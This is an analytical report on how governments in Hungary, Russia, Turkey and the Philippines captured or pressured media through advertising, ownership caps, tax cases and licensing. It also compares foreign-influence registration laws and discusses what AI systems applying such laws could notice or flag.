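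An AI system that checks payments for a bank would have only an expired certificate to go on. The law would require it to stop the donation, whether the charity forgot to apply or the ministry never replied. A system that advises the charity could lawfully do more. It could prepare the renewal as soon as the six-month window opens, keep proof of every submission, and warn the trustees that the Act offers no appeal against a refusal. It could also tell them that the constitution allows them to petition a High Court against unlawful official action, including a failure to decide.

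## Hungary: state advertising, the KESMA foundation and the 2026 change of government

Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz, which governed Hungary from 2010 to 2026, weakened critical newspapers and broadcasters without issuing orders against them. State bodies advertised elsewhere, businessmen close to the party bought outlets, and in 2018 the government exempted a merger of nearly 500 friendly titles from competition review. The International Press Institute's *Tisza’s victory offers historic opportunity for media freedom reform in Hungary* (2026) cites an estimate that Fidesz controlled 80 per cent of the media market, directly or indirectly. Fidesz lost the April 2026 election, and the new government has to work out how to dismantle this system without using the same methods.

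### The regulator and the buyers

In 2010 Fidesz won two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution without any other party. Its media laws of 2010 and 2011 put public television, public radio and the state news agency, MTI, under one body, MTVA. They also created a regulator, the National Media and Infocommunications Authority (NMHH), with a five-member Media Council that awards broadcasting frequencies. Parliament elects the council's members to nine-year terms by a two-thirds vote. That threshold normally forces a government to agree on candidates with the opposition, but Fidesz could meet it alone and filled all five seats.

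Most newspapers and websites changed hands through ordinary sales. Magyar Telekom, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, sold the news site Origo in the winter of 2015–16 to a company linked to the government's circle. In October 2016 the publisher Mediaworks closed Népszabadság, the largest opposition daily. Within weeks a firm connected to Orbán's childhood friend Lőrinc Mészáros bought Mediaworks, and by the end of 2017 allied businessmen owned every regional daily.

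In March 2020 Miklós Vaszily, a pro-Orbán businessman, bought half of the company that sold advertising for the news site Index. In July Index's management dismissed the editor-in-chief, and more than 70 staff resigned. Many of them founded a new site, Telex.

RTL Klub, the biggest commercial television channel, was critical of the government and had a foreign owner that did not want to sell. In 2014 parliament introduced a tax on advertising revenue that fell mainly on RTL, with rates rising to 40 per cent in a band that hardly any other company came near. The European Commission opened an inquiry, and parliament replaced the scale with a single low rate in 2015. The Commission then ruled that the original tax had been unlawful state aid to RTL's smaller competitors. The EU's courts overturned that decision in 2019 and 2021, because member states may tax large turnovers at higher rates.

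### Where the state advertised

The Hungarian state was one of the largest advertisers in the country. Orbán's Cabinet Office spent 88 billion forints on advertising between 2020 and 2024, and nearly 30 billion of that, about a third, went to Mediaworks. Népszava's *Közel 30 milliárd forintot költött el reklámra a Rogán Antal vezette propagandaminisztérium* (2026) takes these figures from contracts that the investigative outlet Átlátszó analysed. Origo received about half a billion forints of state advertising in six months, and the right-wing site Pesti Srácok received 200 million, according to Német (2026), in *Az Origo fél év alatt félmilliárdot, a Pesti Srácok kétszázmilliót szakított állami*. The Cabinet Office also paid talk shows and podcasts to host experts it supplied.

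Much of this money passed through agencies owned by Gyula Balásy. In November 2026 the NMHH described how they had spent its advertising budget. It had paid two of his companies 1.5 billion forints since 2019, and the largest item was a public education campaign about the internet. Its staff repeatedly objected to the agencies' choice of publications and asked for others that would reach the audience better. The agencies rarely agreed, preferring to negotiate a larger discount from the sellers they favoured, according to Portfolio's *Az NMHH szerint Balásy Gyula cégei több lapban sem voltak hajlandók hirdetni* (2026).

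The staff concluded that some publishers were in effect blacklisted. The blacklist included the news sites 24.hu and 444 and the weeklies HVG and Magyar Narancs, which reported critically on the government. It also included the women's magazine Nők Lapja and the recipe site Nosalty, which share an owner with 24.hu. A recipe site is unlikely to be blacklisted for its own content, so the most likely reason is the owner's other titles.

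The NMHH is an interested party, since it published this evidence after the new government had replaced its president. But the agencies' own emails support the evidence, and the spending figures are consistent with it. 444's *Gyakorlatilag a teljes független média tiltólistán volt Balásyéknál* (2026) reports that on the day of the disclosure the police announced an investigation of Balásy on suspicion of misappropriating entrusted funds and money laundering.

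An editor on such a list could not appeal, because no authority had made a decision about her newspaper. Hungarian law had no rules on how the state should distribute its advertising. An AI system that bought advertising space for a ministry and checked each order only against Hungarian media law would have had no grounds to question the list.

### The donation to KESMA

On 28 November 2018 the owners of most of the pro-government press donated their companies to a new foundation, the Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA, from its Hungarian initials). *Hungary after Orbán* (Fengler, 2026) reports that it received 476 outlets, including all the regional newspapers. Critics took the donation as a sign that the owners had been holding the companies on the governing party's behalf.

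A merger of this size would normally need clearance from the competition authority, which would ask the Media Council for an opinion on media diversity. But the competition act lets the government exempt a merger from this review by declaring it to be of "strategic national importance" in the public interest. The government did so by decree a week after the donation. Opposition members of parliament challenged the decree, and in 2020 the Constitutional Court upheld it. By then, Fidesz's majority had elected the court's judges.

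### Why so little of this was illegal in Hungary

Fidesz could usually change a rule before acting, so its officials seldom had to break one. In other cases there was no relevant rule, as with state advertising, or a private owner took the decisive step. EU law was the main outside check, but it applied to only some of the measures.

| Measure | Position in Hungarian law | Outcome in EU law |
|---|---|---|
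| Advertising tax, 2014 | Act of parliament | Commission ruled against it; EU courts overturned the ruling |
| Steering of state advertising | No law set criteria | European Media Freedom Act has required objective criteria since August 2025 |
| KESMA merger, 2018 | Government decree, upheld by the Constitutional Court | No judgment |
| Refusal of Klubrádió's licence, 2020 | Automatic under the media law | Breach of EU law, February 2026 |
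| Law on foreign-funded NGOs, 2017 | Act of parliament | Breach of EU law, June 2020 |
| Sovereignty law, 2023 | Act of parliament | Court's adviser found a breach; no judgment by July 2026 |

Klubrádió, a commercial talk station in Budapest that often interviewed opposition politicians, had a renewable seven-year contract for its frequency. The Media Council refused to renew it because the station had twice breached a duty to report monthly on its broadcasting quotas. The media law required refusal after a repeated breach, however small, even if the station had already paid a fine and corrected it. The council then advertised the frequency and rejected Klubrádió's bid over errors in the programme schedule and negative net worth, though the call for bids had not mentioned net worth. A Budapest court upheld the refusal to renew, and the station went off air in February 2021. It has broadcast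 only online since then, according to Zaikova in *EU Court finds Hungary unlawfully closed independent radio station "Klubradio"*.

Five years later the EU's Court of Justice found that the refusal, the rejection of the bid and the automatic rule were all disproportionate and infringed freedom of expression. The Court's summary of the judgment, *Failure of a Member State to fulfil its obligations* (2026), adds that the council decided long after the six-week legal limit. The Court did not rule on motive, but Visegrad Insight's *Orbán Lost Licence to Silence Hungarian Media* (2026) called the refusal simply an attempt to silence a critical outlet.

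An AI applying only the media law in 2020 would have refused the renewal, and that would have been correct under that law. EU law takes precedence over conflicting national law, so in principle the official responsible should have disregarded the automatic rule, but in practice few officials would do so before a court had found a conflict. The AI could at least have warned that losing a frequency over two late reports looked disproportionate under EU law. A judgment of this kind obliges a state to comply, but it could not restore the five years of broadcasting that Klubrádió had lost.

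### Three attempts to control NGOs

The government's measures against NGOs drew more attention from the EU because they openly singled out foreign money. The 2017 law required any group that received more than 7.2 million forints a year (about 23,000 euros) from abroad to register and to call itself an "organisation supported from abroad" on its website and publications. Its larger donors were listed in a public register. In June 2020, the Court of Justice ruled in Case C-78/18 that the law restricted the free movement of capital and violated rights to privacy and association. The Court accepted that a state may want transparency about groups with real influence on public life, but the law presumed that every group above the threshold was a potential danger, whatever work it did. Parliament repealed the law in 2021 and told the State Audit Office to report every year on larger NGOs instead.

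In December 2023 parliament passed a law "on the protection of national sovereignty", which set up the Sovereignty Protection Office. The office looked for people and organisations whose work served foreign interests and might influence voters. It could not fine anyone or close an organisation, but it could demand any information, including personal data, pass it to other authorities and publish its conclusions. Nobody could challenge its investigations in court. Its targets included the anti-corruption group Transparency International Hungary and Átlátszó.

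The European Commission referred the law to the Court of Justice in October 2024 (Case C-829/24) but did not ask the judges to suspend it in the meantime (Euronews, 2024). *The EU Commission has blinked first in the face of Orbán's sovereignty*, an EUobserver opinion article, criticised the decision and pointed out that earlier anti-NGO laws had continued to intimidate groups even after the Court ruled against them.

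Advocate General Juliane Kokott gave the Court a non-binding opinion on 12 February 2026. She accepted that a state may act against foreign disinformation and against lobbying or campaigning on a foreign government's behalf. The Commission had never objected to the ban on foreign money for parties and candidates. Kokott found the office's powers partly disproportionate to those aims, because the threat of an accusatory public report and the duty to help identify anonymous sources could lead journalists to censor themselves. She also rejected Hungary's argument that it alone could regulate sovereignty, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Kokott* (2026).

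The bill of May 2025 was the harshest of the government's proposals. It would have made banks block foreign transfers. The office would have proposed organisations for a list, and a listed group that took foreign money without permission would have faced a fine of up to 25 times the amount. It would also have lost the share of income tax that Hungarians can assign to charities. The government shelved the bill in June 2025 after protests at home and abroad, and it lapsed when the new parliament met in 2026.

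### Fidesz's defence

Fidesz politicians have long argued that left-wing and liberal journalists dominated the press after communism, and that the party gave conservative readers their fair share of it. The argument has some basis. In 2010 the best-selling political daily was left-leaning, and a foundation close to the Socialist Party owned part of it. The right's share of outlets was smaller than its share of the vote, although it already had its own daily, Magyar Nemzet, and a news channel.

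The argument could justify founding conservative newspapers, and perhaps subsidising them for a time. It is a much weaker reason for closing Népszabadság, excluding independent reporters from press conferences or withholding advertisements from a recipe site. If the estimate of 80 per cent is anywhere near right, the correction also went past balance.

Orbán's government also denied putting pressure on the media and said that it met EU standards. Anonymous MTI employees published a 482-page dossier of internal messages that appeared to show officials telling the news agency which stories to suppress, including Transparency International's findings on corruption. In August 2026, Orbán's former press chief, Bertalan Havasi, replied that in fifteen years he had made only requests that complied with the law and professional standards, according to the Armenian news site Mitk. Even if the requests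 were legal, a prime minister's office that tells a news agency what to leave out controls its news.

### What the election shows about media capture

On 12 April 2026 the centre-right Tisza party of Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, won two thirds of the seats. Gábor Polyák, a professor of media law in Budapest, said that evening that "propaganda is not all-powerful." The result shows that a government that controls most of the media can still lose. Reuters' *Orban's media empire crumbles after Hungary election defeat* (2026) reports that voters had tired of corruption allegations and a stagnant economy. Friendly coverage could not hide either from them.

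Media capture may have had a large effect even though Orbán lost in 2026, because a larger swing against him could have outweighed it. Fidesz won the elections of 2014, 2018 and 2022 while the capture was growing, and there is no way to know how those elections would have gone with a free press. Capture may have kept Orbán in power for years longer, or reduced the size of his defeat.

The part of the press that Fidesz left alone also mattered. In 2024, a journalist at 444 was the first to report that the president had pardoned a man who helped to conceal sexual abuse at a children's home. The scandal led Magyar to break with Fidesz. He launched his political career in an interview on Partizán, an independent YouTube channel, according to CJR's *Hungary Got a Fresh Start. Will Its Media?* (2026). If parliament had passed the 2025 bill, the government could have cut independent newsrooms off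 from foreign grants in the year before the vote. In Russia, where the authorities can ban an outlet and prosecute people who share its work, a journalist would have found it far harder to set off these events.

### Without state money

The pro-Orbán media began to break up within weeks. TV2, the most popular channel, dismissed its news director and cancelled its main news programme. Index removed its editor-in-chief after admitting that a plan for tax rises it had published during the campaign and attributed to Tisza was not the party's. Magyar promised to end state advertising in KESMA's outlets, and Mediaworks announced a restructuring and redundancies in June. Polyák estimated that only about half a dozen right-wing news outlets could break even in a competitive market.

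These closures are good evidence of how much the outlets had depended on the state. They also leave readers with fewer sources of news. Polyák warned that regional papers might not survive, and in many counties the only daily was KESMA's.

The new government's next change was a law of 23 June 2026 that dismissed the leadership of the public broadcaster and the regulator, and put public media under a board chosen by the government, the opposition and media professionals. A week later, Parliament voted to abolish the Sovereignty Protection Office (Human Rights Watch, *Hungary’s Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished*, 2026). On 7 July the public channels suspended their news and showed an apology for years of lying. The television news returned on 20 August.

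In *Hungary’s initial media reforms are promising but lasting safeguards still needed* (2026), the Committee to Protect Journalists welcomes most of these changes but criticises their speed. Parliament passed the June law without meaningful consultation, and replacing leaders does not by itself make an institution independent.

An incident in August made that warning somewhat more credible. On the evening of the 3rd, the public television channel M1 announced a new editor-in-chief and a new presenter. Magyar commented "I don't think so…" under a post about the news. By noon the next day the broadcaster had cancelled both appointments. No law forbids a prime minister to comment on social media. Havasi used the incident to accuse Magyar of choosing M1's editors himself.

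By November the government had set up new companies to run MTI and the broadcasters and planned up to 160 job cuts. Pester Lloyd's *Ungarns Staatsmedien* (2026) argues that the reform guarantees independence in writing while centralising control. Magyar announced that the 2027 budget would cut public media funding by 63 billion forints from its 2026 level, according to ma.hu's *Magyar Péter 63 milliárdot vonna el a közmédiától* (2026).

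### Can KESMA be undone lawfully?

Tisza has the same two-thirds majority that Fidesz used, so it can make almost anything legal under Hungarian law. It has already amended the constitution to end the president's term early and to limit prime ministers to eight years in office, including past terms, which bars Orbán from returning. Supporters say that officials appointed by Fidesz would otherwise have blocked every reform. Critics say that removing the president weakens legal certainty and invites a future majority to do the same (Gizińska, *Magyar's first 100 days in office*). Zsuzsanna Szelényi, a former Fidesz politician quoted in DW's *Hungary* (2026), describes a "post-illiberal trilemma" in which a government must repair the damage fast, prevent a populist comeback and strictly observe constitutional norms.

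The government's treatment of Fidesz's other foundations shows how it might deal with KESMA. At the end of August the state took over dozens of public-interest foundations, a condition for the release of EU funds. PCh24.pl's *Węgry* (2026) reports that lawsuits are expected. The best known of the foundations, the Mathias Corvinus Collegium, trained young conservatives with income from state shareholdings worth about 1.3 billion euros, which Orbán's government had given it in 2020. Magyar says the measure is not a ban, since the foundations may continue if they find other money, according to taz's *Rückbau in Ungarn*. But although the government set out to end political control of the press, the takeover also made the state sole owner of the conservative opposition weekly Mandiner, which has since dismissed most of its staff, as infoLibre's *Hungría desmonta el entramado de fundaciones con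 el que Orbán blindó su* reports.

The case for taking back those foundations depends on where their wealth came from. KESMA is different because private owners gave it its newspapers, even if state advertising had kept many of them in business. The new asset-recovery law might still apply. As Gizińska summarises it, the state can reclaim assets acquired unlawfully or through "privileged access based on political connections". The first ground requires proof of an offence, but the second could cover almost any purchase by an Orbán ally. Unless the statute defines it tightly, officials will have the kind of discretion that the European Court of Human Rights criticised in Russia's law.

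A competition review would be easier to defend. Magyar has promised to examine how KESMA was created, and he could ask the competition authority to apply the test from which the 2018 decree exempted it. KESMA would face the same rules as any other merger, and could argue its case and appeal. The objection is that its owners relied on a decree that the Constitutional Court had upheld, so a forced break-up eight years later would be retroactive. A review of only KESMA's present market power would partly avoid this problem, but there might be little left to break up by the time it ended.

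Ending state advertising in KESMA's titles by name would still leave the government choosing which outlets get the money. Magyar Nemzet, now a KESMA paper, makes a similar complaint about a planned government press fund. The weekly Magyar Hang, which says it helped bring Magyar to power, is short of money. Magyar Nemzet's *Hiába tolták Magyar Péter szekerét, most bajban van a Magyar Hang* (2026) notes that such outlets could soon receive public funds from the government they supported. The paper has an obvious interest in saying so, and concedes that nobody yet knows whether Magyar Hang will benefit. CPJ, which has no such interest, also wants the fund protected from political favouritism. It lists fair and transparent rules for state advertising among the reforms Hungary still lacks. Under a rule based on audience size, Magyar Nemzet and 444 would both qualify for advertising whichever party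 was in power.

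## Ownership caps, tax cases and friendly buyers in Russia, Turkey and the Philippines

Orbán's allies bought much of Hungary's press through private sales. In Russia, Turkey and the Philippines, governments used caps on foreign shareholdings, tax codes and company registration rules to pressure media owners. These laws have ordinary purposes and could affect any company, but critics in all three countries say officials used them against particular outlets for reasons unrelated to those purposes.

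### Russia: the 20 per cent cap

In October 2014 Putin signed a law that limits foreign owners to 20 per cent of any Russian media company. Owners above the limit had until February 2017 to reduce their stakes, according to *Putin Signs Bill Curbing Foreign Media Ownership Into Law* (2014). Many countries restrict foreign ownership to stop outsiders from steering domestic news. FARA's exemption for news organisations uses the same 20 per cent figure, but an American newspaper above the limit does not have to reduce its foreign ownership.

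Parliament adopted the law two weeks after deputies introduced it. Many journalists saw it as a response to Western sanctions over Ukraine, and some speculated that it was aimed at a few foreign-held titles, such as the business daily Vedomosti and Forbes magazine, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *Russia media ownership* (2014). However, the law covers all mass media, and Vadim Dengin, one of its sponsors, said it would affect some 30 outlets. Every foreign owner above the limit had to sell, so any selection came in the drafting of the law and the choice of buyers, not in enforcement.

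Three foreign companies each owned a third of Vedomosti. The Finnish publisher Sanoma had a reason to sell apart from the new law, because it had announced in 2013 that it would leave Russia. In April 2015 it agreed to sell its share, together with the English-language newspaper The Moscow Times, to Demyan Kudryavtsev, a Russian internet entrepreneur. The Calvert Journal's *Sanoma closes deal to sell stake in Vedomosti* reports that the Vedomosti stake sold for about 6 million dollars and that none of Russia's most prominent businessmen would take part in the purchase. The British group Pearson and the American group Dow Jones sold him the rest that November, citing the new law, according to DW's *'Vedomosti' foreign shareholders retreat* (2015).

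Sale to a Russian buyer did not make The Moscow Times friendly to the Kremlin, and Russia has since banned it. Vedomosti kept much of its independence until March 2020, when Kudryavtsev announced that he would sell it and a new acting editor-in-chief, Andrei Shmarov, arrived. The Moscow Times reported that within three weeks Shmarov had changed a headline about Rosneft, the state-controlled oil company, and deleted a column that criticised its head, Igor Sechin. According to Taipei Times (2020), his journalists also said they could no longer cover opinion polls that were unfavourable to Putin. Ivan Yeryomin, who ran a little-known regional news agency, bought Vedomosti at the end of May.

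Vedomosti's own reporters, working with Forbes Russia and the news sites Meduza and The Bell, reported that Kudryavtsev's investment company had financed the 2015 purchase with a 24.2-million-euro loan from the state-run Gazprombank. A bank owned by Rosneft had held the debt since 2017, which helped to explain why Rosneft mattered. Kudryavtsev has always maintained that he used his own and his partners' money, according to The Bell's *A newspaper for an oil baron* (2020). Three of the investigators, Lysova, Golunov and Yakoreva, disclose in *Conspiring with these people* (2020) that they had all worked at Vedomosti and that Lysova had sat on its board until that March.

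The loan gave Rosneft a hold over the paper that the ownership records did not show. *Putin Allies Said Angling to Wrest Paper From WSJ, FT* (2014), a news report from the day after Putin signed the law, described a plan, backed by the presidential administration, to buy all three stakes through an intermediary before a group loyal to Putin took over. The report relied on three unnamed people, and Kudryavtsev kept the paper for more than four years, a long time if he was only an intermediary. The debt and the deleted column are stronger evidence of capture than the reported plan.

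### Turkey: the Doğan tax fines and the 2018 sale

Doğan Yayın owned more than half of Turkey's newspapers and two major television stations in 2009. Its outlets had reported on the ruling party's failings and on an Islamic charity scandal involving the party. The tax authority, which the Finance Ministry controls, fined the group 826 million lira ($537 million) that February and another 3.7 billion lira ($2.4 billion) in September, according to a Freedom House report hosted on Refworld. The New York Times' *Europeans Criticize Turkey Over Threats to Media Freedoms* (2009) put the total demand at 5.7 billion lira, which apparently includes back taxes and interest.

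Most of the February fine concerned the sale of a quarter of Doğan's television company to the German publisher Axel Springer. The authority claimed that the group had not paid the tax on the sale on time. In the larger case, it accused the group of hiding income from share sales between its own companies. Tax offices commonly pursue disputes like these, and the Turkish government insisted that this was purely a tax matter.

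Critics pointed to the size of the fines and the government's other actions. The September fine was about equal to the value of the whole company, according to The World (2017). The prime minister's office had also withdrawn the accreditation of six Doğan journalists. Koray Argun, an Istanbul lawyer, told Inter Press Service's *RIGHTS-TURKEY* (2009) that even if the February case had merit, a group that did not criticise the ruling party would probably not have received such a fine. His argument is plausible, but neither he nor the government compared the fine with fines on other companies for similar mistakes.

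In the first case, the tax office asked for the judges to be replaced, citing press reports that Doğan called fabricated, but a higher court refused. The judges then cancelled a fine of 772.5 million lira, most of the February total, while the larger case continued, according to Trend. The ruling does not establish the tax office's motive, because a wrong assessment can be an honest mistake.

The Turkish Competition Authority also investigated Doğan, and a company with more than half of a country's newspapers is a reasonable target for a competition authority under any government. The investigation opened on 9 September 2009, the month of the larger tax fine, which looks like coordinated pressure. But in 2011 the authority found that the group had abused its position in the market for newspaper advertising, according to its *Investigation concerning the Doğan Group Companies concluded* (2011).

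In 2011 Doğan sold two dailies, Milliyet and Vatan, to the Demirören family, whose business interests include energy and construction. In 2018 it sold them the rest, including the daily Hürriyet and the channels Kanal D and CNN Türk, for 916 million dollars. The state-owned Ziraat Bank lent Demirören 675 million dollars, nearly three quarters of the price. The loan had a ten-year term, no repayments for the first two years and a very low interest rate, according to a T24 report cited in Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkish public bank financing Erdoğan-ally takeover of Doğan media*. In 2008 state banks had lent 750 million dollars to another government-linked company to buy the Sabah and ATV media group.

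The loan is better evidence of political interest than the sale, since a private bank would probably have wanted terms more favourable to itself for lending to a newspaper buyer. Media Ownership Monitor's *Demirören Group* reports that President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and his wife had also been witnesses at a marriage linking the Demirören family with the owners of the Sabah group. According to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, the new owners dismissed several experienced journalists and changed editors after the sale, and all of the group's outlets became pro-government, though the group's ability to criticise Erdoğan had already weakened before then. By 2021 Demirören was in talks to restructure about 2 billion dollars of debt, including money it had borrowed to buy the media companies, according to Daily Sabah (2021), so its papers still depended on its lenders.

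Turkey can also act against a media company whose owner refuses to sell. The broadcasting regulator can fine a channel or take it off the air, and a court can put a company under state-appointed trustees during a criminal investigation.

### The Philippines: a clause in Rappler's contract

The Philippine constitution allows only citizens, and companies that citizens wholly own and manage, to own or manage mass media. Filipino companies work around this limit with Philippine Depositary Receipts (PDRs), which let foreigners share in a company's dividends without owning or voting its shares. In 2015 the news site Rappler raised money by issuing PDRs to two American investors, Omidyar Network and North Base Media. The following year Rodrigo Duterte became president, and Rappler reported critically on his war on drugs, in which thousands of people died.

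In December 2016 the government's chief lawyer, Solicitor General Jose Calida, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate Rappler, and in January 2018 the SEC ordered its closure. The SEC had a real legal point, because Omidyar's contract required Rappler's parent company to consult the holders of its PDRs before taking certain steps. The SEC called this "negative control" by a foreigner. It said it first saw the clause during the investigation, since Rappler had issued the PDRs under an exemption from registration. GMA News' *No Palace hand in OSG request for SEC to probe Rappler* quotes Calida as saying of foreign control, "It should be zero percent." He denied that the president's office was behind his request and said that nobody was above the law.

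The journalist Ellen Tordesillas thought the SEC's arguments seemed solid but doubted that Calida would have challenged an outlet that supported Duterte. The SEC had allowed the broadcasters ABS-CBN and GMA to issue PDRs too, though the comparison is imperfect because the SEC objected to a particular clause in Rappler's. The telephone company PLDT is a better comparison for the penalty. The opinion article *A pattern of harassment* points out that nobody tried to revoke PLDT's certificate of incorporation after the Supreme Court ruled against its ownership structure. The SEC could have told Rappler to remove the clause instead.

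Omidyar donated its PDRs to Rappler's staff, which removed the problem. In July 2018 the Court of Appeals upheld the SEC's finding but told it to consider the effect of the donation. Duterte's spokesman took the ruling as proof that the case had nothing to do with press freedom. Four years later the SEC confirmed the closure without holding a hearing or reading the terms of the donation.

The Court of Appeals reversed that decision in July 2024. The judges found that Filipinos wholly owned and managed Rappler, and that the SEC had behaved "like a bull seeing red". They wrote that Rappler had received "preferential treatment—a negative one", according to *Rappler wins appeal vs SEC shutdown order* (2024). A year later the court rejected the SEC's request to reconsider and referred to the agency's "bias". The Solicitor General's office then dropped its planned appeal, and on 20 January 2026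 the Supreme Court declared the case closed, according to *SC ends decade-long case to shut down Rappler* (2026). The same office had asked for the investigation under Duterte, and the constitution had not changed since. The change of president may explain why it dropped the appeal, but so may its two defeats in court.

Prosecutors had meanwhile built other cases on the same PDRs. The tax bureau argued that Rappler's parent company was a dealer in securities and should have declared the money from investors as taxable income. One of the five tax cases concerned 294,258 pesos of value-added tax, roughly 5,000 dollars. In January 2023 the Court of Tax Appeals acquitted the company and Rappler's head, Maria Ressa, in four cases, ruling that a holding company that raises capital for its subsidiary is not a dealer. Clapano (2023), in *Rappler acquitted in final tax evasion case*, reports that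 another court acquitted them in the fifth that September.

In June 2025 a judge dismissed charges against Ressa and five colleagues under the Anti-Dummy Law, which punishes Filipinos who act as fronts for foreign owners. GMA News' *Pasig RTC junks Anti-Dummy Law case vs. Maria Ressa, other Rappler execs* quotes the judge calling the evidence "grossly insufficient". The prosecution had adopted the SEC's findings without showing what each person had done. Ressa's 2020 conviction for cyber libel concerned an article rather than ownership. In March 2026 the Solicitor General asked the Supreme Court to overturn the conviction because the charges had come too late.

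Rappler won almost all its cases but still suffered heavy losses. It says banks refused its business, advertisers stayed away, and it had to close its Jakarta bureau, according to *Court of Appeals restores Rappler's media license* (2024). It kept publishing throughout because the closure order did not take effect during the appeals. On 1 December 2026, Ressa was the first prosecution witness at Duterte's International Criminal Court trial on charges arising from the drug war.

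### What one file leaves out

If a tax office had given an AI the papers on Doğan's sale to Axel Springer and asked whether the tax was late, the AI might have agreed with the office or with the judges who cancelled the fine. Either way, it would not have learned why the office had opened the file. An AI reviewing the 2018 sale would have had even less to go on. Doğan stated in its filing on KAP, Turkey's public disclosure platform, that the parties negotiated the price and prepared no valuation report, which is normal enough for a private deal. A competition official would mainly ask about market shares, which don't depend on the wedding or the terms of the Ziraat loan.

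Comparable cases would be the most useful evidence, as with India's cancelled certificates. An AI inside the tax office could ask how many other companies had made the same mistake, how many of those the office had audited, and what it had fined them. The AI should also ask who requested the investigation and whether the penalty was the lightest that would have fixed the problem. In a merger, it would need to know who was lending the money, on what terms, and whether other buyers could have borrowed on the same terms.

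Some of the clearest evidence appears only after the official has had to decide. Shmarov deleted the column about Sechin five years after Kudryavtsev bought his first stake in Vedomosti, and the Philippine court found bias more than seven years after the SEC's order. An AI that approved the original transaction could not have known about these later events, but it could have recorded its doubts and asked for a later review.

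Not every audit of a critical newspaper is an attack. Sanoma wanted to leave Russia anyway, Doğan abused its market position, and Omidyar's contract contained a questionable clause. If an AI refused to process any case against a critic, media owners could escape tax by publishing criticism. But an AI that processed every file without asking how officials had chosen it would speed up selective enforcement and make it look neutral.

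An AI that follows the law does not have to treat these questions as political. The Philippine judges treated the SEC's bias and its refusal to look at the donation as legal faults, and they restored Rappler's certificate. In a country whose courts apply that rule, evidence of how a target was selected is part of the legal analysis. A tax official who declined to say how the office had picked Doğan would be withholding information the AI needed to answer fully.

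## Features that separate a repressive law from a disclosure rule

Nobody could have foreseen the Doğan fines or the Rappler case by reading Turkey's tax code or the Philippine constitution. Laws on foreign influence are easier to judge from their wording, because some cover only people who work for a foreign government, while others cover anyone who accepts foreign money. Britain, Australia and the European Union have passed or proposed laws limited to work for foreign governments. Comparing the Russian and Georgian laws with these as well as FARA is fairer than comparing them with FARA alone.

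### The British, Australian and EU schemes

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which took effect on 1 July 2025, has two tiers. According to the UK Home Office's *What is the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme*, the political influence tier covers activities that a foreign state instructs someone to carry out to influence political decisions, elections or parties. Whoever makes such an arrangement has 28 days to register it. The enhanced tier covers a much wider range of work for a few states, including Russia and Iran. *The UK's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme is live*, a guide from the compliance company VinciWorks, gives the example of a London hotel that hosts an investment event for the Russian embassy and must register it within ten days.

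The Home Office does not treat foreign money alone as an instruction. A charity need not register a foreign government grant that has no specific conditions on its use, according to Bond (2025), a network of British charities that work abroad. The OECD adds that money can also count as a direction if the donor gives it expecting the recipient to use it in a particular way. Bond's *The Foreign Influence Registration Scheme is coming* (2023) describes a wildlife charity that has a grant from USAID, the American aid agency, on condition that it presses governments, including the British one, to act. Under the draft guidance, the charity would have to register but could continue its campaign.

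Australia's Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme, which dates from 2018, covers people who try to influence politics on behalf of a foreign government, a foreign political party, or an entity or individual related to either. A parliamentary committee that reviewed the scheme in 2024 was concerned by the low number of registrations and the lack of enforcement, and concluded that it "has failed to achieve its intended purpose" despite a high compliance burden (Parliament of Australia 2024, *Committee comment*). The government has agreed in principle to change the definition of an entity that a foreign government controls.

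The EU's proposed directive is not yet law. CIVICUS described it in 2025 as shelved, but work on it continued. The European Parliament adopted its position on 27 November 2025 by 392 votes to 88, with 133 abstentions, and the member states agreed theirs on 2 December 2026 (Council of the EU, *Transparency of interest representation*, 2026). Parliament and the member states now have to negotiate a common text.

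The proposal would require anyone who lobbies in the EU for a non-EU government to register. The public could see the annual amounts, the countries and the main aims, according to the European Parliament's *Transparency of lobbying carried out on behalf of a third country government*. The Parliament wants to exclude media services, legal advice and academic research. It would also exclude foreign grants unrelated to lobbying, the Greek news site Insider.gr reports.

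### The laws compared

| Law | Who must register or apply | Political activity | Label or public record | Limits beyond disclosure | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, since 2022 | Anyone with foreign "support" or under foreign "influence" | Very broad, and publishing is enough | "Foreign agent" on every publication | No teaching, advertising, public events or candidacy | Justice Ministry, with courts only afterwards |
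| Georgia, 2024 law | NGOs and media with 20% foreign funding | Not needed | "Organisation pursuing the interests of a foreign power" | None in this law | Justice Ministry can register a group without its consent |
| Georgia, 2025 Act | Agents of any foreign person or body, and perhaps groups it mainly finances | Very broad | Statement on materials that an agent distributes for a foreign principal | Possibly a ban on work after a faulty filing | Agent registers, State Audit Office can go to court |
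| India | Anyone who wants to accept foreign donations | Parties and political organisations may not accept them | No label | No foreign money without permission, no passing it on | Home Ministry |
| Hungary, 2017 to 2021 | NGOs with more than 7.2 million forints a year from abroad | Not needed | "Organisation supported from abroad" | None | Group registered itself |
| United States (FARA) | Agents acting at a foreign principal's order, request or direction | Very broad | Statement on materials that an agent distributes for a foreign principal | None | Agent registers, Justice Department can go to court |
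| Britain, political tier | People whom a foreign power directs | Influence on political decisions, elections and parties | Public register | None | Person registers, Home Office can demand information |
| Australia | People acting for a foreign government, party or related body | Influence on politics or government | Public register | None | Person registers with the government |
| EU proposal | People lobbying for a non-EU government | Influence on policy, law or public decisions | Public register | None, but see below | Person registers with a national authority |

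The first column is the most informative. FARA and the British scheme require that someone abroad directed or requested the work. Under Hungary's 2017 law and Georgia's 2024 law, receiving foreign money was enough. Human Rights Watch points out that foreign-agent laws mainly target civil society and the media, while commercial lobbyists doing the same work escape. Georgia's 2024 law would not cover a Tbilisi consultancy that a foreign government paid to lobby ministers, although a parliament that wanted to expose foreign influence would start with such firms.

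Definitions of political activity distinguish repressive laws from disclosure rules less well than critics often suggest. The European Parliament's *Establishing harmonised requirements in the internal market on transparency of interest representation* (2025) lists conferences, opinion polls, surveys and open letters as possible forms of lobbying, and Russia's definition of political activity includes several of these. But the EU's list matters only for someone who already works for a foreign government. In Russia, almost anyone with a foreign contact meets the requirement for a foreign link, so the definition of political activity is nearly the only limit on who the law covers, and it is far too broad to be an effective one.

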